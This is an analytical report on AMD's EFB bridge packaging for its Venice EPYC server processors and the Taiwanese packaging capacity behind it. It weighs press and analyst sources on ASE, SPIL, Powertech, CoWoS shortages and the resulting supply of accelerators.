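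Powertech's chairman, DK Tsai, later gave a more precise date. At the end of July, *Powertech bets on AMD FOPLP mass production in 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that the AMD fan-out panel-level packaging (FOPLP) project was on schedule and should enter mass production by mid-2027. In late August, *AMD, Broadcom book most of Powertech's FOPLP capacity ahead of 2027 ramp* (Han, 2026) reported that customers had already booked most of the capacity Powertech planned to build, with AMD and Broadcom behind the demand. These bookings are evidence that large customers want the panels, but give little indication of the yield Powertech will reach.

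In AMD's release, Tsai said that panel-based EFB would support high-volume production of processors "like 'Venice.'" Powertech's panels will enter mass production more than a year after the announcement, too late for the Venice processors that AMD sells in volume in 2026. Those processors need wafer-based packaging, but the panels could be used for later Venice production or its successors.

### Is AMD trying to avoid CoWoS?

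Much of the Taiwanese coverage treated EFB as a way around TSMC's packaging shortage. Supply chain sources told DIGITIMES that AMD was looking for alternatives to CoWoS because capacity was still tight and AMD had limited access to it. A second DIGITIMES article, *AMD backs Taiwan EFB packaging chain to cut CoWoS reliance*, put this interpretation in its headline and described a "non-CoWoS AI chip packaging supply chain" in a picture caption. Industry observers quoted by udn were more cautious, saying that Nvidia was taking most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and that this gave Taiwan's packaging companies an opportunity with other customers.

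AMD had reason to look for alternatives, given its small share of CoWoS capacity and its growing competition with Nvidia for CoWoS-L. But DIGITIMES quotes anonymous sources and does not say whether they knew AMD's plans or were guessing from the announcement.

Su described the plan differently in Taipei. According to Wang, she praised CoWoS and said AMD was happy with TSMC's progress. She said supply would not be a "big concern," although AMD had to plan ahead to get enough. She presented EFB mainly as a way to lower the cost of advanced packaging, and said it was "still early in EFB development." AMD was investing in capacity for both techniques and would divide its products between them according to demand.

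Su would have been unlikely to complain publicly about TSMC's packaging even if AMD could not get enough of it, because TSMC makes AMD's most important wafers and she had visited the company on the same trip. Still, AMD's products support her account, at least for 2026. The MI455X uses CoWoS-L. Earlier EPYC processors connected their chips through the substrate, so moving Venice to EFB does not free any CoWoS capacity that AMD was already using.

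EFB lets AMD give its server processors denser wiring without competing for more CoWoS capacity. If Venice had needed CoWoS, it would have used packaging capacity that AMD needs for accelerators. AMD is therefore avoiding further dependence on CoWoS rather than replacing it.

AMD could use EFB in accelerators again, given Su's comment about dividing products according to demand, but TSMC would still have to do any hybrid bonding first.

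## July to November 2026: the Venice processor, the first named use

AMD launched Venice in July 2026 as the EPYC 9006 series, and the largest version was shipping by November. At an event in Las Vegas on 4 and 5 November, AMD disclosed that this version uses EFB to join its chips. AMD has not published measurements of the bridges, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of what the bridges contribute.

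### Eight compute chiplets and two I/O dies

The largest Venice processors fit a socket called SP7. According to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet that covered the event, the package measures 76 by 80 millimetres and draws up to 600 watts. It holds up to eight compute chiplets, which contain the processor cores, and two I/O dies, which handle the connections to memory and the rest of the computer. Each I/O die connects to four compute chiplets and to the other I/O die.

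AMD makes two kinds of compute chiplet for Venice. According to XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores*, one has 32 compact cores and 128 megabytes of cache, and the other has 12 faster cores and 48 megabytes. Eight chiplets therefore provide either 256 or 96 cores. The table compares the 256-core version with the densest model of Turin, the previous generation.

| | Turin, 192 cores | Venice SP7, 256 cores |
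|---|---|---|
| Compute chiplets | 12 | 8 |
| Cores per chiplet | 16 | 32 |
| I/O dies | 1 | 2 |
| Memory channels | 12 | 16 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 614 GB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per chiplet | 51 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Links between dies | Through the substrate | EFB |

Venice has fewer chiplets than Turin and much more memory bandwidth, so each chiplet's share of the bandwidth is about four times as large. Venice's total of 1.6 terabytes per second requires MRDIMMs, a faster type of memory module. With ordinary modules the total is about 1 terabyte per second, which still gives each chiplet about two and a half times as much as in Turin.

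AMD had shown an opened Venice package in January, four months before it announced plans with ASE and SPIL. Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* noted that the compute and I/O dies appeared to use some form of advanced packaging. Eight small pieces of silicon lay beside the I/O dies, and Chips and Cheese thought they were either structural filler or capacitors to steady the power supply. Capacitors in spare space would match AMD's 2018 patent application. The package also suggests that the Venice design was well advanced by January and that much of the work remaining in May was qualification.

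### Replacing the links through the substrate

Dhavaleswarapu says the link through the substrate in fourth-generation EPYC processors is a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser). The sending chip moves data from many slow internal wires onto a few fast ones, and the receiving chip spreads it out again. The circuits at both ends use energy and add delay, but the substrate has too little room to give every bit its own wire.

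Suppose a Venice chiplet has to receive 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, per second. AMD has not published the speed of each wire, but at an assumed 4 gigabits per second, the chiplet needs 400 data wires. Fitting them in one layer would take 8 millimetres of chip edge on a substrate with 50 wires per millimetre, but less than 1 millimetre on a silicon bridge with 500 to 1,000 wires per millimetre. The bridge therefore lets AMD use many slow wires with simpler circuits at each end.

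Bridges also restrict where the chips can go. Turin's longer links through the substrate allow up to 16 compute dies around one I/O die, some of them well away from it. In Venice, each compute die has to sit close to an I/O die because bridges work best over short distances. This may be one reason Venice has two I/O dies, though the additional memory channels also need space along the edges.

Venice has nine connections, including the link between the I/O dies. If each has its own bridge, the package contains 19 dies, made up of eight compute chiplets, two I/O dies and nine bridges, not counting the small pieces beside the I/O dies. In 2021, SPIL gave the same maximum for its package, 19 dies including nine bridges. AMD may have used a different number of bridges, since one bridge can serve two neighbouring chiplets.

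From AMD's picture of the package, Mynavi's writer calculated that an interposer under all the dies would measure about 50 by 38.5 millimetres, or 1,925 square millimetres. An EFB module for the same dies would be about that size, which is 54 percent larger than the module in SPIL's early certified device but well below the 3,000 square millimetres that SPIL's engineers tested in 2024.

The writer guessed that AMD had chosen EFB because it was much cheaper than CoWoS-L and fast enough for links between processor chips. The MI200's bandwidth supports the guess about speed, since each of its memory stacks delivered 400 gigabytes per second over EFB, twice what a Venice chiplet needs to use its share of the memory. The writer also thought the module was close to the size limit for CoWoS-S. This is less convincing because the MI355X has eight memory stacks beside its processors on a CoWoS-S interposer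 that is almost certainly larger than 1,925 square millimetres.

Access to packaging capacity may have mattered as much as cost. About 25 modules of this size fit on a wafer, so a million Venice processors would take roughly 40,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimated that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in all of 2025.

### The reports of CoWoS-L

In July, several months before the disclosure, the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that some high-end Venice models were expected to use CoWoS-L. TrendForce's *AMD Unveils MI455X Targeting Nvidia Rubin; TSMC 2nm, CoWoS-L Demand Seen Rising* (2026) repeated the claim in English. The newspaper's sources also expected TSMC to pass some chip-on-wafer orders to ASE.

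The evidence for EFB is better. AMD linked EFB to Venice in May, and Mynavi's account of the November event describes it as the connection in the SP7 package, without limiting it to certain models. SP7 is already the high-end version, so it is unclear which high-end models the July report meant. The newspaper may have confused EFB with CoWoS-L, which is built in much the same way, or treated AMD's two announcements on 21 May as one.

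The July report's forecast of 2027 for processors based on Zen 7, the successor to Zen 6, is also doubtful. AMD's *AAI 2026* gives 2028 for the server versions. The newspaper could have meant desktop processors, but it did not make that clear.

The confusion continued after the November event. udn's *超微Venice進入量產出貨 台積電2奈米助陣！鴻海、仁寶等迎商機* credited the improvements in Venice partly to TSMC's advanced packaging. According to the same article, AMD attributed lower power and shorter delays between the dies to "packaging innovation", without mentioning TSMC's packaging. TSMC makes the 2-nanometre compute chiplets, and the reporter probably assumed that it packaged them too.

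TSMC may stack some of the dies in Venice before the bridges go in. *4つのプラットフォームで全方位を制す、AMD「EPYC 9006」のラインナップ全貌とZen 6/6cの実装戦略* (2026), a column at ASCII.jp, compares photographs of the two kinds of compute chiplet and suggests that the 32-core one is too small to hold its cache in a single layer. It infers that the cache lies on a separate die underneath, which would require hybrid bonding. This is a guess from photographs, and AMD presents stacked cache as the special feature of a later version, Venice-X. Even if the guess is right, the stacking would be a separate step from EFB, and each finished stack would go onto the bridges like an ordinary chip.

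### How much power the bridges save

In a 2024 comparison of packages, AMD put EFB at 0.2 to 0.3 picojoules per bit. Venice's full memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, or 12.8 trillion bits per second. If all of it crosses from the I/O dies to the compute chiplets, the links draw 12.8 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 10⁻¹² = 3.8 watts at the higher figure, which is less than 1 percent of the socket's 600 watts.

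The saving depends on how much energy the same traffic would have used in the substrate. Dhavaleswarapu's comparison has no figure for substrate links, so the table uses several possible values.

| Energy per bit | Basis | Power at 12.8 Tb/s | Share of 600 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 pJ | Upper end of AMD's range for EFB | 3.8 W | 0.6% |
| 0.5 pJ | UCIe target for a standard package | 6.4 W | 1.1% |
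| 1 pJ | Upper limit in *RailX* for links inside a package | 12.8 W | 2.1% |
| 2 pJ | Assumed, for a much less efficient link | 25.6 W | 4.3% |

EFB would save about 3 watts compared with an efficient substrate link and about 22 watts compared with the least efficient one in the table. At 1 picojoule per bit, the saving would be 9 watts, or 1.5 percent of the socket's power.

Software can treat Venice's memory as a single pool or divide it into as many as four regions. With a single pool, about half of each chiplet's memory traffic goes to the far I/O die, so it also crosses the link between the two I/O dies. That adds 6.4 trillion bits per second of link traffic, bringing total power to 5.8 watts with EFB and 19.2 watts at 1 picojoule per bit, so the saving rises to about 13 watts. Traffic between the chiplets' caches would add more, but real programs rarely use the full memory bandwidth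 all the time.

A few watts matter more in the low-power models. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* lists one with 256 cores at 400 watts, and Mynavi gives a range of 1.2 to 2 watts per core at that setting. Saving 9 watts would power about six more cores.

This calculation is only illustrative, because AMD's energy figure covers 2.5D packages in general and the links in Venice may differ. It is still accurate enough to show that packaging accounts for a small part of the efficiency gain, since the links would improve efficiency by only 1 or 2 percent. AMD claims that its top model has up to 1.8 times the performance of the best Turin processor and 1.5 times the performance per watt. In November, according to udn, it claimed twice the performance of Turin and 40 percent better performance per watt in general-purpose tests.

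Most of the rest probably comes from the manufacturing process and the cores. Jacobs reports in *AMD's 256 core Epyc Venice enters production on TSMC's 2nm node* that TSMC estimates its 2-nanometre process uses 25 to 30 percent less power than the 3-nanometre N3E at the same performance. That alone would raise performance per watt by 33 to 43 percent. CGMagazine's *AMD Just Unveiled A 256-Core Monster With Its New EPYC Venice CPUs* reports AMD's claim that its compact Zen 6 core completes about 27 percent more instructions per clock cycle. Multiplying the two gives a gain of at least 69 percent, more than AMD claims. The real combined gain has to be smaller, partly because larger cores use more power and AMD makes the I/O dies with an older process.

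AMD's performance estimates also disagree with each other. StorageReview lists launch scores of 4,900 for the top Venice model and 3,240 for Turin on SPECrate 2017, a standard processor benchmark. That is a 51 percent improvement, but AMD's claim of 1.8 times is for the same benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* later found that a pair of the 256-core processors was up to 93 percent faster than the previous generation. None of these tests separates the effect of the package from the other changes.

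### Latency and bandwidth

The links may help more with speed than with power, but AMD gave no figure for the shorter delays it claims. Mynavi's writer could not tell how long a chiplet takes to reach memory attached to the other I/O die. Turin has only one I/O die, so its data never has to make that crossing. Venice could save time on each link but lose some of it when data has to travel through both I/O dies.

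There is no published bandwidth for the individual links either. In Turin, the wide form of the connection carries 64 bytes per clock cycle in each direction, according to Chips and Cheese. At an assumed clock of 2 gigahertz, that is 128 gigabytes per second. A Venice chiplet needs about 200 gigabytes per second to use its share of the memory bandwidth, so its link would have to carry about 60 percent more than Turin's. If AMD gave the link no more bandwidth than that, EFB provides much more wiring than it needs.

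### What is shipping, and who packages it

AMD began ramping up production of Venice at TSMC in May. At the July launch, StorageReview reported that SP7 processors were in production and that server makers would have systems in the fourth quarter. AMD has scheduled the other versions for 2027.

| Version | Largest configuration | Planned availability |
|---|---|---|
| Venice SP7 | 256 cores | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
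| Venice SP8, a smaller package | 128 cores | First half of 2027 |
| Venice-X, with stacked cache | 96 cores | Second half of 2027 |
| Verano, with low-power memory | Up to 72 fast cores or 192 compact ones | Second half of 2027 |

In November udn reported that Venice was in volume production and shipping. The first server racks AMD had certified for Venice were due the same month. SP7 had therefore stayed on schedule, though *AMD EPYC 9006 Venice Unveiled* (Chiappetta, 2026) listed the wait for Venice-X and Verano among the drawbacks.

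The shipping version uses EFB, so at least one packaging line must have passed AMD's qualification, which settles one of the questions the May announcement left open. Venice volumes could become large, because AMD had 46 percent of global server processor revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mercury Research figures in Tom's Hardware's *AMD begins production ramp of 256-core EPYC Venice*. But Turin will remain part of AMD's server sales for some time, and AMD has not said how many Venice processors it has shipped.

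AMD has not said which company packages which version. It named both ASE and SPIL for wafer-based EFB in May, and SPIL has the longer record with this kind of package because it made the bridge in the MI200. The July report of orders for ASE does not show who packages which version either, since it concerned chip-on-wafer work for CoWoS. SPIL, ASE or both most likely package the SP7 version, but nothing public shows how they divide the work.

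The later versions are less certain to use EFB. Mynavi mentions EFB only for SP7. The SP8 processors use the same kinds of compute chiplet in a package of 62.5 by 80 millimetres, so they probably use the same links. AMD has not disclosed Verano's packaging. The schedules of SP8 and Venice-X would allow AMD to build some of them on Powertech's panels, which should enter mass production by mid-2027, but AMD has announced no plan to do so.

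Venice-X will need both bridges and hybrid bonding if it uses the same links as the other SP7 processors. Each of its eight compute chiplets has 144 megabytes of cache, compared with 48 in the ordinary version, for a total of 1,152 megabytes. Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s Venice-X maxes out family at 5.3 GHz* traces the stacked cache to the Milan-X processors of 2022, the first in AMD's server line to use hybrid bonding.

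### Venice in the Helios rack

Helios uses a special version of the SP7 processor, the EPYC 9G76, to manage its accelerators and supply them with data. StorageReview reports that every compute tray in the rack has one. *AMD Reworks EPYC Venice Packaging With Zen 6 for Denser AI Racks* (2026), a blog post about AMD's January presentation, gives a ratio of one Venice processor to four MI455X accelerators. The post is a weak source, and its figure of 4 nanometres for the I/O dies disagrees with the 2 and 6 nanometres that AMD (2026) lists for Venice. But the ratio fits Mynavi's report that four of the processor's six groups of fast data lanes connect to the accelerators, which would give each accelerator one group.

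A rack of 72 accelerators therefore has 18 Venice processors. Each processor needs a package made with EFB, and each accelerator needs one that depends on TSMC's hybrid bonding and CoWoS-L.

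## June to December 2026: new packaging lines and the shortages that remain

ASE and SPIL spent the second half of 2026 building packaging lines for Venice and for many other companies' chips. Their parent, ASE Technology Holding, raised its 2026 capital spending plan to $10.5 billion in July and $11.5 billion in October. AMD's Taiwan plan of more than $10 billion covers 11 named companies over several years, so AMD can be paying for only a small part of what the group is building.

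### What ASE and SPIL are building

The group calls its most advanced packaging and testing LEAP, short for leading-edge advanced packaging. It raised its forecasts at each quarterly call with analysts. The July figures below come from StatementDog's transcript of the call, *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), and the 2027 targets set before October come from TrendForce. The other figures come from press reports of the April and October calls, mainly udn's *日月光法說會／LEAP需求超預期 財務長：明年動能更強、資本支出續高* and *日月光上調資本支出 全力搶食測試、CPO大餅*.

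| Forecast | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 2026 | $8.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $11.5 billion |
| LEAP revenue, 2026 | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion | $4.0 billion |
| LEAP revenue, 2027 | $5.5 billion | At least $7.5 billion | About $8 billion |
| Full-process revenue, 2026 | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Full-process revenue, 2027 | No figure | No figure | More than $1 billion |

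In full-process packaging, ASE or SPIL joins the chips together and then mounts the finished module on its substrate. For most CoWoS products, the two companies do only the mounting. EFB should count as full-process work, since the packaging company builds the bridge layer and does every later step.

The LEAP forecast for 2026 rose by half a billion dollars over the year while the full-process forecast did not change, so the additional revenue came from other work. In April the group's chief financial officer, Joseph Tung, put LEAP at about 75 percent packaging and 25 percent testing. If that was still true in October, packaging accounted for about $3 billion of the forecast, and only a tenth of that was full-process. Much of the rest probably came from mounting modules that TSMC had already assembled.

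Full-process packaging should grow faster than the rest in 2027. udn's *日月光大手筆擴產 AI晶片接單增添動能* reports Tung's forecast of more than $1 billion, and udn's *日月光10月營收威風！業績連四月攻頂 先進封測躍集團投資重心* adds that yields were good enough for volume shipments. In July, Tung told analysts that the business was still under development and that its profit margins did not yet reflect its potential.

ASE gives revenue for this work but not the number of wafers. At the $17,000 price Epoch AI gives for a CoWoS-L wafer, $300 million would pay for roughly 17,600 wafers and $1 billion for roughly 58,800. TSMC could process the larger number in two weeks at 130,000 wafers a month, the middle of the estimates for 2026. But AMD used only about 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, so the new capacity is large for a customer of its size.

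Some of this revenue may well come from Venice. On the July call, the analyst Charlie Chan said his team had concluded that ASE's full 2.5D packaging was for a processor using x86, the instruction set that AMD's and Intel's processors share, and that this business would triple in 2027. Tung neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that the packaging side of LEAP included full-process work and some new packages.

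The description fits Venice better than anything from Intel, which has its own bridge technology for server processors. A tripling would also take full-process revenue from $300 million to $900 million, close to Tung's forecast three months later. At 25 Venice modules per wafer and the CoWoS-L price, $300 million in revenue would correspond to about 440,000 packaged processors, and $1 billion to about 1.5 million. EFB should cost less than CoWoS-L, so the same revenue could cover more processors. The estimate assumes that Venice accounts for all of the full-process work, which ASE has not said.

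### Clean rooms and the order of construction

ASE's growth was limited by capacity rather than demand. Ken Hsiang, its head of investor relations, said in July that near-term growth depended on how fast the group could install equipment and finish buildings. Its chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said that growing 12 or 13 percent in the next quarter required 12 or 13 percent more capacity. In April, Tung had said that the availability of suitable buildings and clean rooms was a main limit on expansion, and about two-thirds of the spending he added that month was for buildings and their utilities.

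By July the group had 13 new buildings under construction. It had also bought existing factories to renovate, which is faster than building new ones. Wu counted seven of these factories and Tung counted eight. By early November the group had 22 building projects in Taiwan, and it expected more than half of them to start adding capacity in 2026 or 2027.

The October plan divides the $11.5 billion into about $7 billion for equipment and $4.5 billion for buildings. ASE spent $2.7 billion on equipment in the first half of the year, and ASE Technology Holding reported another $2.1 billion for the third quarter. That leaves $2.2 billion for the last three months, close to the third-quarter amount, so equipment spending is on track. Spending on buildings started more slowly, with $1.4 billion in the first half.

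Only part of the equipment is for joining chips. In the third quarter the group spent slightly more on testing than on packaging, $1,067 million against $991 million. AI chips need a lot of testing, but a new tester does not increase the number of bridge packages that ASE or SPIL can assemble. Forty percent of the equipment that ASE added to its plan in October is for mainstream chips. Counting the whole $11.5 billion as spending on AI packaging would therefore greatly overestimate the new capacity.

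| Project | Announced investment | Purpose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luzhu, Kaohsiung, two phases | About NT$100 billion ($3.1 billion) | Advanced packaging | First phase opened on 13 November 2026 |
| Renwu, Kaohsiung, newest site | NT$248.9 billion ($7.8 billion) | Testing | In stages, 2028 to 2029 |
| Sites in Kaohsiung and Tainan | NT$123.7 billion ($3.9 billion) | Packaging and testing | Approved in November 2026 |

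The first two rows come from udn's *日月光加速擴充先進封測產能 砸2,489億興建高雄新廠*. The third row probably overlaps with the Luzhu row because both include the same science park, so their amounts should not be added together.

Luzhu is the project most relevant to packages like EFB. ASE expects its two phases to bring in about NT$80 billion ($2.5 billion) a year at full capacity. The first phase opened in November but may not have been fully equipped, and the second had only just broken ground. Two other factories ASE had recently acquired for LEAP were due to start increasing production in early 2027, so most of the new capacity will arrive too late for the first Venice processors.

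ASE is also preparing to build bridge packages on panels. Its automated line uses square panels 310 millimetres on a side, smaller than the common size of 510 by 515 millimetres. In July Wu expected production to start by the first quarter of 2027, but by November the target was the first half of 2027. The line will support FOCoS-Bridge, the ASE package that closely resembles EFB. Each panel fits 16 modules of 5.5 reticles, compared with nine on a wafer. The line could give AMD a second source of panel-based bridge packages besides Powertech, but AMD would have to qualify it first.

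Although ASE is profitable, Tung expected the group to spend more cash than it earned for some time because of this expansion. Its net debt rose from 47 percent of equity at the end of June to 66 percent at the end of September. He said in July that the current projects would provide enough space into 2028 and perhaps part of 2029. If spending on AI falls before then, ASE will have buildings it cannot fill.

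### Who gets the new lines

AMD is one of several customers asking for space, and Nvidia has closer ties to SPIL. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, an unnamed industry executive, the report's only source for the claim, said that Nvidia was providing billions of dollars for factory space and equipment to expand CoWoS packaging at SPIL. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters, and ASE declined to comment on what it called market rumours.

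Other evidence makes the account plausible. Tung said on the October call that the group would pay for its expansion partly through trade financing arranged with customers, though he did not name them. SPIL's chairman had already said that the Taichung plant that opened in January 2025 was meant to meet Nvidia's demand. What Nvidia would get in return is unknown. A customer that pays for a line normally expects first use of it, but the terms could also let SPIL sell unused capacity to other customers.

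Before the AI boom, SPIL struggled to attract customers for advanced packaging. Tan reports in *日月光成長加速！旗下矽品CoWoS、CPO背後貴人：輝達！研發大將還原10年布局新賽道* that SPIL had built a 2.5D line similar to CoWoS before 2017 and could even make the interposer. Ma Kuang-hua, then a vice president of research at SPIL, said that Nvidia and AMD went elsewhere when they saw that it could process only a few hundred wafers a month. Without those customers, SPIL had little reason to build a bigger line. Financing from a customer solves this problem because the customer takes on part of the risk before production starts.

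SPIL's relationship with Nvidia has since grown well beyond one plant. An unnamed analyst told Tan that Nvidia asked for SPIL and Amkor to handle the substrate-mounting stage of CoWoS when TSMC ran short of capacity. Nvidia has also announced plans to raise SPIL's co-packaged optics capacity to at least 15 times its current level by mid-2027. These packages put the parts that convert electrical signals into light next to the chips. Chiang Tung-sheng, who leads research at SPIL, warned that the multiple sounds impressive mainly because production is still small. But SPIL is expanding its site at Erlin in Changhua, and the industry believes the expansion is for optics, which will also need engineers and clean rooms.

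SPIL also has a financial reason to want EFB work. Chai Huan-hsin, another analyst quoted by Tan, said SPIL's profit on CoWoS work is limited by the royalties it pays TSMC. EFB is based on SPIL's own package, so SPIL probably pays TSMC no royalties on it and can keep more of the price.

When an analyst asked about competing methods in July, ASE's Wu said "our focus is to support the CoWoS," although the group was also working with customers on Intel's EMIB and would add other methods if customers wanted them. He did not mention EFB, but the question was about Intel, so the omission does not mean EFB is unimportant to the group. Still, AMD's package has to compete with larger programmes.

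Smaller customers are reserving capacity too. According to cnyes's list of ASE news, *#日月光 新聞*, the chip designer Aspeed had signed a long-term contract for the group's advanced packaging by 1 December. Aspeed makes the chips that let operators manage servers remotely, so it sells into the same data centres as AMD. Demand for older packaging was also strong, particularly for industrial, power and storage chips. Hsiang said even the wire bonding lines were short of capacity in July.

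No single customer dominates the group's packaging and testing sales. In the third quarter of 2026, the five largest customers accounted for 46 percent, and only one, which ASE does not name, accounted for more than 10 percent. Every other customer spent no more than about NT$15 billion ($475 million) in the quarter. The figures don't show whether AMD spent more or less than that, or how much space it has reserved.

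### Amkor and Arizona

In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor announced a 10-year agreement under which TSMC will buy advanced packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. TSMC already makes wafers there, and Amkor is building a packaging and test campus nearby. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) said the agreement was meant to expand these services in the United States. The companies did not disclose volumes, prices or which customers' chips Amkor would package.

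The agreement could help AMD, although AMD is not part of it. If Amkor finishes modules that TSMC would otherwise have packaged in Taiwan, TSMC will have more packaging capacity for other customers. The effect depends on which steps Amkor takes over. Mounting modules on substrates and joining chips to the interposer use different lines, so taking over one step would not free capacity for the other. Neither step includes hybrid bonding.

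Amkor is expanding, but on a smaller scale than ASE. Amkor (2026) expected capital spending of about $2.5 billion for the year, less than a quarter of ASE's plan. Its third-quarter sales were $1.99 billion, almost the same as a year earlier, while ASE's assembly and test revenue grew by half. Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, reported growing customer commitments, but these are evidence of future work, not of capacity available in 2026.

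ASE has been slower to build in the United States. Kao (2026), in *台積電美廠牽對手長約 日月光：我不會缺席*, reports that SPIL was still planning its Arizona investment when Wu discussed it after ASE's shareholder meeting in June. Wu welcomed the agreement between TSMC and Amkor and said ASE would not be absent from the American market. He plans to develop an automated line in Taiwan, reduce its costs, and then copy it abroad. The EFB capacity AMD uses over the next year or two will therefore almost certainly be in Taiwan.

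### What Su asked for in October

Lisa Su returned to Taipei in October 2026, less than five months after AMD announced its plans. According to *AMD will Chip-Produktion kräftig ausweiten* (Lee and Ersen, 2026), she told reporters on 6 October that AMD had already raised its chip supply in 2026 and would raise it considerably again in 2027. She had come to secure capacity at TSMC and at Foxconn, which assembles servers. She expected demand to stay very high for several years and said AMD needed more advanced wafer capacity. AMD was planning three to five years ahead.

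AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026) reports the promised increase, but Su gave no number of chips or percentage. The increase may cover server processors, accelerators, PC chips or some combination of these, since AMD sells all three.

Su said AMD would invest more in Taiwan's supply chain because demand still exceeded supply (Focus Taiwan, *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows*, 2026). MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026) gives a larger but vague amount in its headline. If the phrase refers to the same kind of spending as the May plan, the total has at least doubled. But it could include memory from South Korea, where Su went next. As in May, it is unclear how much would go to packaging and how much AMD would have spent on orders anyway.

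In May she had said that supply would not be a big concern, but by October her comments on packaging were less relaxed. When Reuters asked her that month whether Powertech's panels could be an alternative to TSMC's packaging, she did not answer directly. She called CoWoS and advanced packaging "super important," said that "we do need more capacity overall," and again praised TSMC as a partner. Her answer shows that AMD wanted more packaging capacity, but not whether packaging was delaying any particular product.

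### Wafers, memory, packaging and substrates

Su's request for more wafers matches what TSMC's customers had been saying since January. The shortage affects both of AMD's main products because they use the same 2-nanometre process. Each Helios rack needs 576 compute dies made with that process for its 72 accelerators, and another 144 compute chiplets for its 18 Venice processors. AMD also wants to sell Venice for ordinary servers. When 2-nanometre wafers are scarce, the company has to choose between processors and accelerators, even with a larger EFB line.

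She declined to say whether AMD would take part in a possible new TSMC factory in Texas. Such a factory would come too late to help in 2027.

Memory was also short. Su told reporters in Taipei that AMD was working with Samsung and SK Hynix to secure enough. The most specific claim about 2027 comes from *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026), published by the investment newsletter Money Morning, which reports that Micron had already committed much of its output for that year and that HBM was sold out well ahead. The newsletter is weak evidence because it sells stock ideas, but its claim agrees with Epoch AI's expectation in May that the memory shortage would last through 2027.

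The MI455X needs 50% more memory stacks than Nvidia's Rubin. But it runs them at a lower speed, so AMD could in principle use stacks that are too slow for Rubin. It is not public whether the memory makers sell AMD many of these slower stacks.

A memory shortage would also delay a large customer. Schneider (2026) writes in *AMD-Aktie vor neuem Schub* that Anthropic is due to start using MI450 accelerators in the first half of 2027. She also notes that AMD lists memory supply and outside manufacturers' ability to deliver as risks in its quarterly report. Companies list many risks in these reports, so this shows that AMD depends on these suppliers, but not that it expects them to fail.

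Packaging remained tight despite the new lines. Wu said on the July call that CoWoS was still limited by capacity, and that he would welcome any alternative with the same yield. Chan, the analyst on that call, expected TSMC to expand CoWoS by about 70 percent in 2027, and put the consensus forecast for Nvidia's growth at 50 percent. If both forecasts are right, other customers should have more capacity available, though larger interposers could use up the extra.

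TSMC is also preparing to replace the round CoWoS wafer with a panel version called CoPoS. It had a pilot line by April 2026 and expected to begin production within a couple of years. JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan suggested on ASE's call that some of ASE's full-process work came from TSMC leaving older methods to its partners. Wu said the division of work would depend on the foundry, its customers and their intellectual property. He said some packaging has to stay with TSMC because other companies cannot access the most advanced wafers. If TSMC continues to leave older methods to its partners, ASE and SPIL could take over more of the wafer-based CoWoS work as TSMC moves to panels.

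There is less evidence about substrates, though Su said in August that AMD was trying to get more of them. ASE reported in July that prices for materials and components were rising, but did not mention substrates specifically. EFB makes substrates easier to produce, but AMD still needs one for every processor.

### Does EFB increase the supply of accelerators?

A Helios rack cannot ship without its 18 Venice processors. Each missing processor would hold up four accelerators, even if TSMC had finished them on time. A shortage of EFB capacity could therefore limit accelerator shipments, although no current AMD accelerator uses EFB.

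AMD is unlikely to run out of host processors first, because they are a small part of what it sells. A million accelerators would need 250,000 hosts, which would take 10,000 wafers at 25 modules per wafer. If packages were short, AMD could give racks priority over ordinary servers. It might not be able to move finished processors from servers to racks, since the EPYC 9G76 is a special version, but it could assign packaging slots to that version.

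The more common argument is that EFB keeps Venice off the CoWoS lines. How much this helps depends on how AMD would otherwise have packaged Venice. The table assumes that AMD can get 100,000 CoWoS-L wafers a year, that each has room for nine accelerators, and that AMD wants a million Venice processors for ordinary servers plus one for every four accelerators. It also assumes that there are enough dies and memory, and it ignores failed packages.

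| How AMD packages Venice | CoWoS-L wafers left for accelerators | Accelerators | EFB wafers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links through the substrate, as in Turin | 100,000 | 900,000 | 0 |
| EFB | 100,000 | 900,000 | 49,000 |
| CoWoS-L for the rack hosts, substrate links for the rest | 91,700 | 826,000 | 0 |
| CoWoS-L for every Venice | 55,000 | 495,000 | 0 |

EFB allows 82 percent more accelerators than putting every Venice on CoWoS-L, and 9 percent more than using CoWoS-L only for the hosts. The 9 percent gain falls to 4 percent if the MI455X's interposer is so large that only four fit on a wafer. EFB adds no accelerators compared with links through the substrate.

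Turin is the best guide to what AMD would have done, since it shows that a server processor can work well without 2.5D packaging. AMD is unlikely to have given up almost half its accelerators to put every Venice on CoWoS-L. It would more likely have kept the older kind of link and accepted less bandwidth or more power per chiplet. If so, EFB makes Venice a better processor but doesn't increase the number of accelerators AMD can make.

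EFB could even reduce the industry's total output of accelerators, because the 49,000 EFB wafers in the table need clean rooms, grinding machines and engineers that ASE and SPIL could have used for CoWoS. The same number of CoWoS wafers, at nine accelerators each, would be enough for about 440,000 accelerators. Most of these might not have been AMD's, given Nvidia's position at SPIL. They would also have needed several million stacks of HBM, so when memory is the scarcest input, the real loss is much smaller or zero.

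This loss would disappear if AMD's money paid for lines that would not otherwise exist. But ASE was shorter of finished buildings and installed equipment than of money, as it still had NT$457 billion (about $14 billion) of unused credit at the end of September. In 2026 and 2027, a prepayment would therefore mainly secure AMD a place in lines that ASE was already building. A commitment lasting until 2029 is more likely to add capacity, because ASE can start another building in response.

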